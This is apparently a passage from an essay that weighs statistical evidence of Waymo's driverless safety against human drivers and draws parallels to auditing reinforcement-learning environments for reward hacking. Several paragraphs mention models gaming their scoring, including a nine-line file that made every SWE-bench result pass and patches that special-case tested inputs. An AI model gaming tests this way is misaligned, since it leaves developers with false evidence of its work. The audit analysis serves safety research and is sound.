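Google's project became Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in five US metropolitan areas. That month, Waymo (2026) said its cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week. At this pace, they drive as far in six weeks as RAND's hypothetical fleet would in a year.

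The record is long enough to settle the question for injuries. Waymo's figures imply that human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have been in about 1,020 crashes with a reported injury, including 58 with a serious injury or a death. Waymo's cars were in about 180 crashes with a reported injury, including 3 with a serious injury or a death. With three serious crashes, the 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate is 7.75 divided by the miles driven, or 0.029 per million miles. The human rate is 0.21 per million miles, about seven times that bound.

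An independent study supports the general finding. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles with human driving in the same places. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The researchers could not calculate a rate for any other company because the others do not publish the number of driverless miles. Similarly, an auditor cannot calculate an upper bound on the exploit rate if a vendor reports no reward hacks but does not give the number of episodes.

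The record supports much weaker conclusions about deaths. At least two fatal crashes have involved driverless Waymo cars. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker* describes one in San Francisco in January 2025 as the first fatal crash of a truly driverless vehicle. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025) reports another that September. A motorcyclist hit the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and a second car then ran over the rider and drove away.

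At the national rate for 2013, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271.3 million miles, with a 43% chance of two or fewer. With two deaths, the upper bound on the death rate is 2.3 per 100 million miles, about twice the human rate, and any further death would raise it. This comparison is rough because the national rate includes freeways and rural roads. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to test for a difference in fatal crashes, and it reports deaths only together with serious injuries.

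The human rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so a comparable rate for Waymo has to include a crash in which another driver hit the Waymo. If only deaths that were the fault of Waymo's software counted, and there were none, the upper bound would be 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. That is almost exactly the human rate, but the two figures would not be comparable. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, warns that companies have an incentive to choose a favourable baseline, for example by counting only crashes that were mostly the car's fault.

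### The clean record in Atlanta

Waymo's record in Atlanta is the closest match to a clean audit. By the end of March 2026, Waymo had driven 5.4 million miles there without a crash that caused a serious or fatal injury. At the human crash rate, the expected number of such crashes over that distance is about 1.2. If Waymo's cars were as dangerous as human drivers, the chance of seeing none would be e^(−1.2), or 30%.

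The upper bound is 3 divided by 5.4 million miles, or 0.56 crashes per million miles, while Waymo estimated the human rate at 0.23. The Atlanta data alone therefore could not rule out a crash rate twice that of human drivers. Waymo claimed statistically significant improvements in Atlanta only for the more common outcomes, airbag deployments and injuries of any severity.

Its website nevertheless lists the serious-crash rate as 0.00 and the difference from human drivers as −100% in three cities with very different amounts of evidence. The table uses Waymo's figures through June:

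| City | Miles driven (millions) | Serious crashes expected from human drivers | Chance of none at the human rate | 95% upper bound per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 15% | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 3% | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10.1 | 0.004% | 0.045 | 0.15 |

In Los Angeles, the absence of serious crashes is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. In Austin, it is just enough evidence at 95% confidence. In Atlanta, Waymo would need about 13.6 million miles without a serious crash to support the same claim.

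Waymo may not get the failure-free miles it needs in Atlanta. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a federal crash report from October 2026. A speeding car in Atlanta hit an SUV, then struck a Waymo that had stopped to let it pass, and two of the speeding car's passengers alleged serious injuries. Waymo relies on police reports to decide whether an injury is serious, and it counts crashes regardless of fault. If this crash counts as one with a serious injury, the distance needed in Atlanta rises to about 21.5 million miles.

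The best evidence that Waymo's cars are safe in Atlanta comes from other cities. At the company's overall rate, a serious crash would be expected only about once in 90 million miles, so it is unsurprising that Atlanta has had none. Applying this evidence to Atlanta assumes that its roads are similar enough to those in the other cities, though among human drivers, the rate of serious crashes is about four times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. An auditor who uses earlier audits of other environments as a prior likewise assumes that those environments are similar enough to the one being audited.

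### Larger fleets and changing software

One response to RAND is that larger fleets would cover the distance much faster. The software engineer Derek Jones called the 400-year figure "just silly" in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a reply on the same mailing list. He calculated that 100,000 cars, each driving for one hour on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. At its June 2026 pace, Waymo would reach that distance in just over 40 years.

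Jones's arithmetic is right, but a larger fleet doesn't reduce the number of deaths the estimate requires. If the cars have the human death rate, 96 people die during those 8.8 billion miles, whether the driving takes 14 years or 400. Kalra and Paddock asked whether developers could demonstrate safety before releasing the cars to the public, and putting 100,000 cars on public roads would already mean releasing them.

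Developers can limit the harm by expanding in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a method called confidence bootstrapping. A company starts with little driving and calculates a conservative lower bound on the chance of completing a limited future period without a failure. As failure-free miles accumulate, the bound rises and the company can justify more driving.

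A more serious objection is that the software changes while the miles accumulate. Koopman notes that any software update or change in the driving environment could invalidate earlier experience. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) is stricter and accepts test miles as evidence for a reliability claim only if the cars ran the same version of the software. If Waymo updated its software every week, each version would drive about 4 million miles, and a week without a serious crash would give an upper bound of 0.75 serious crashes per million miles, more than three times the human rate.

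Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases. It argues that splitting them would reduce statistical power, that researchers routinely pool different versions of safety technologies, and that most of its miles are recent. It also evaluates each release separately before putting it on the road. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the service's effect so far. Applying the result to next month's software assumes that the update did not make it less safe, and the pooled miles provide only indirect evidence for that.

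In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) tried to model the changes directly. They used 51 months of Waymo's test data, which included 528 disengagements, occasions when a human driver took over from the software. They fitted several models of how reliability grows as developers fix faults, checked each model's past forecasts and corrected its bias. The best forecasts gave a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles until the next disengagement. They warn that even an accurate model cannot give high confidence about the latest change, because that change might have sharply increased the failure rate and the model would not reflect the increase until another failure occurred.

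They also suggest that miles driven before a software update may still be useful evidence if the car has a simple safety system that can stop it whatever the main software does. If that system stays the same, overall safety might change little between updates. They consider this a first approximation at best, since new driving software also changes the situations the safety system has to handle.

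Waymo's cars and the places they drive are also changing. In July 2026, the company announced that it was preparing driverless operations in four more cities and had begun testing a new vehicle model with a specialist on board.

### Learning about deaths from lesser crashes

Another reply is that researchers can learn from more frequent, less severe events instead of waiting for deaths. In RAND's figures, human drivers had about 71 reported injuries for every death. If driverless cars had the same ratio, an 82% reduction in injuries would imply an 82% reduction in deaths, and millions of miles would be enough to show it.

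Waymo's record shows why the ratio may differ. About one injury crash in 18 is serious or fatal among human drivers in its areas, compared with about one in 60 for Waymo's cars. A forecast of Waymo's serious crashes based on the human ratio would therefore have been too high by a factor of more than three. There is no reason to expect the ratio of deaths to serious injuries to be more stable.

The ratio changes because the cars avoid some kinds of crash better than others. Waymo reports that its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes. Driverless cars may also fail in ways that human drivers do not. Kalra and Paddock mention cyberattacks, which could kill people without any earlier rise in minor crashes.

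Disengagements are an even less reliable guide. Zhao and colleagues call it wrong and potentially dangerous to treat the disengagement rate as a measure of safety, partly because companies would then have an incentive to reduce disengagements instead of accidents. The level of detail in the log also matters. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by not intervening when it should. If the log records only that the monitor failed, not how, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to use the data cautiously.

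An auditor can similarly count failed attempts to cheat, which leave traces and may be more common than successful reward hacks. Many failed attempts are a good reason to distrust a count of zero successes. But the ratio of attempts to successes also varies with the prompt, as the earlier experiments that forbade cheating showed.

### Shortening the test with prior evidence

RAND's calculation assumes no knowledge of the car beyond the miles it has driven. In a message that Jones quotes, Strigini finds this unrealistic because nobody would develop such a vehicle without taking precautions that justify some confidence in it before it drives.

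Zhao and colleagues used conservative Bayesian inference, the worst-case method described earlier, to calculate how such confidence changes the number of miles needed. In their example, a company aims for a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. If it is 90% confident before road testing that its cars meet this target, it needs 69 million miles without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers, compared with RAND's 275 million. If it is 10% confident, it needs 476 million.

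A single death removes the advantage of prior confidence. To support a claim of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles after one death, a company with 90% prior confidence needs 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior. The worst prior that fits the company's belief puts the 90% on rates so low that a death would be almost impossible, so a death counts heavily against the belief that the cars met their target.

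It is also hard to justify 90% confidence in a hundredfold improvement before the cars have driven on public roads. Zhao and colleagues suggest relying on simple safety systems that engineers can verify by conventional methods, but describe the general problem of supporting such strong prior beliefs as unsolved.

Simulations provide some evidence about deaths. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The simulations reproduce crashes that human drivers have had, so they cannot reveal crashes that only the software would cause.

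The closest equivalent of a simple safety system in an environment is a barrier between the model and the scoring code. If the tests run in a separate container that the model cannot reach, an engineer can check that barrier without running any episodes. The barrier would rule out exploits like the nine-line file that turned every SWE-bench result into a pass, but not a patch that special-cases the tested input, so it justifies prior confidence about only some kinds of exploit.

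### How far the parallel goes

For both cars and training, the test is much smaller than the later exposure. The hypothetical training run is only 200 times as long as its audit, whereas Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, about 11,000 times the 275 million miles in RAND's test. If every car had the highest death rate consistent with no deaths in a test of that length, about 32,700 people would die each year, as many as died in crashes with human drivers in 2013.

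A model in training changes even more often than a car's software. If the developer updates the model after every 1,000 episodes, the run of 2 million episodes will go through 2,000 versions. Even if a version's 1,000 episodes were independent and had no observed exploits, the upper bound on its exploit rate would be 0.3%, ten times the audit's original figure.

The failure rates also tend to change in opposite directions. A crash gives engineers a reason to correct the fault, whereas a reward hack earns a reward, so training makes it more likely unless someone notices. Assuming a constant rate may therefore be too pessimistic for cars that engineers keep improving, but it can be far too optimistic for a model in training.

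Hacks are also easier to miss than deaths. US companies have to report serious crashes of driverless cars to the federal government, and somebody would almost certainly notice a death in any case. The sensitivity of a death count is therefore close to one, which an auditor can rarely assume for a count of hacks.

The auditor's job is easier in other respects. Episodes run on computers, many at a time, and nobody gets hurt when one goes wrong. Auditing all 20,000 environments with 20 episodes each would take a fifth as many episodes as the training run, whereas a fifth of a year's driving in the United States is about 600 billion miles. An auditor can also provoke failures by telling the model to cheat or showing it the tests, while a car company can attempt the equivalent only in simulation or on a closed track.

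The auditor can also inspect what the model will encounter. An environment is a program, so a reviewer can read its verifier, submit deliberately wrong answers and correct the tests before training starts. If an environment is too difficult to repair, the developer can discard it. A robotaxi company can similarly avoid certain roads or weather, but it can't rewrite an intersection or list every situation its cars will meet. The developer's pool of environments is finite and known in advance, so a developer who lacks enough clean episodes can still improve the pool by examining it. This is the strongest reason not to apply RAND's pessimism directly to environments.

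Cars, however, have human drivers as a benchmark. The benchmark is imperfect because the US death rate changes over time, falling from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and because IIHS estimates that about a third of injury crashes go unreported. But researchers can still use it to judge whether an upper bound is low enough. For example, 0.35 serious crashes per million miles is not yet good enough in Atlanta, where human drivers have 0.22.

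Reward hacks have no benchmark equivalent to the human driver's failure rate. An upper bound of 0.03% on the exploit rate may be low enough for a short run with a strong penalty for changing the model, but too high for a long run with a weak penalty. The developer therefore has to choose the threshold based on the planned training, before seeing the audit's result. The nearest substitute for the human benchmark is an earlier pool that the developer audited in the same way and then trained on without trouble. This comparison is weaker the more the two training runs differ, and it requires that the developer could have detected trouble in the earlier one.
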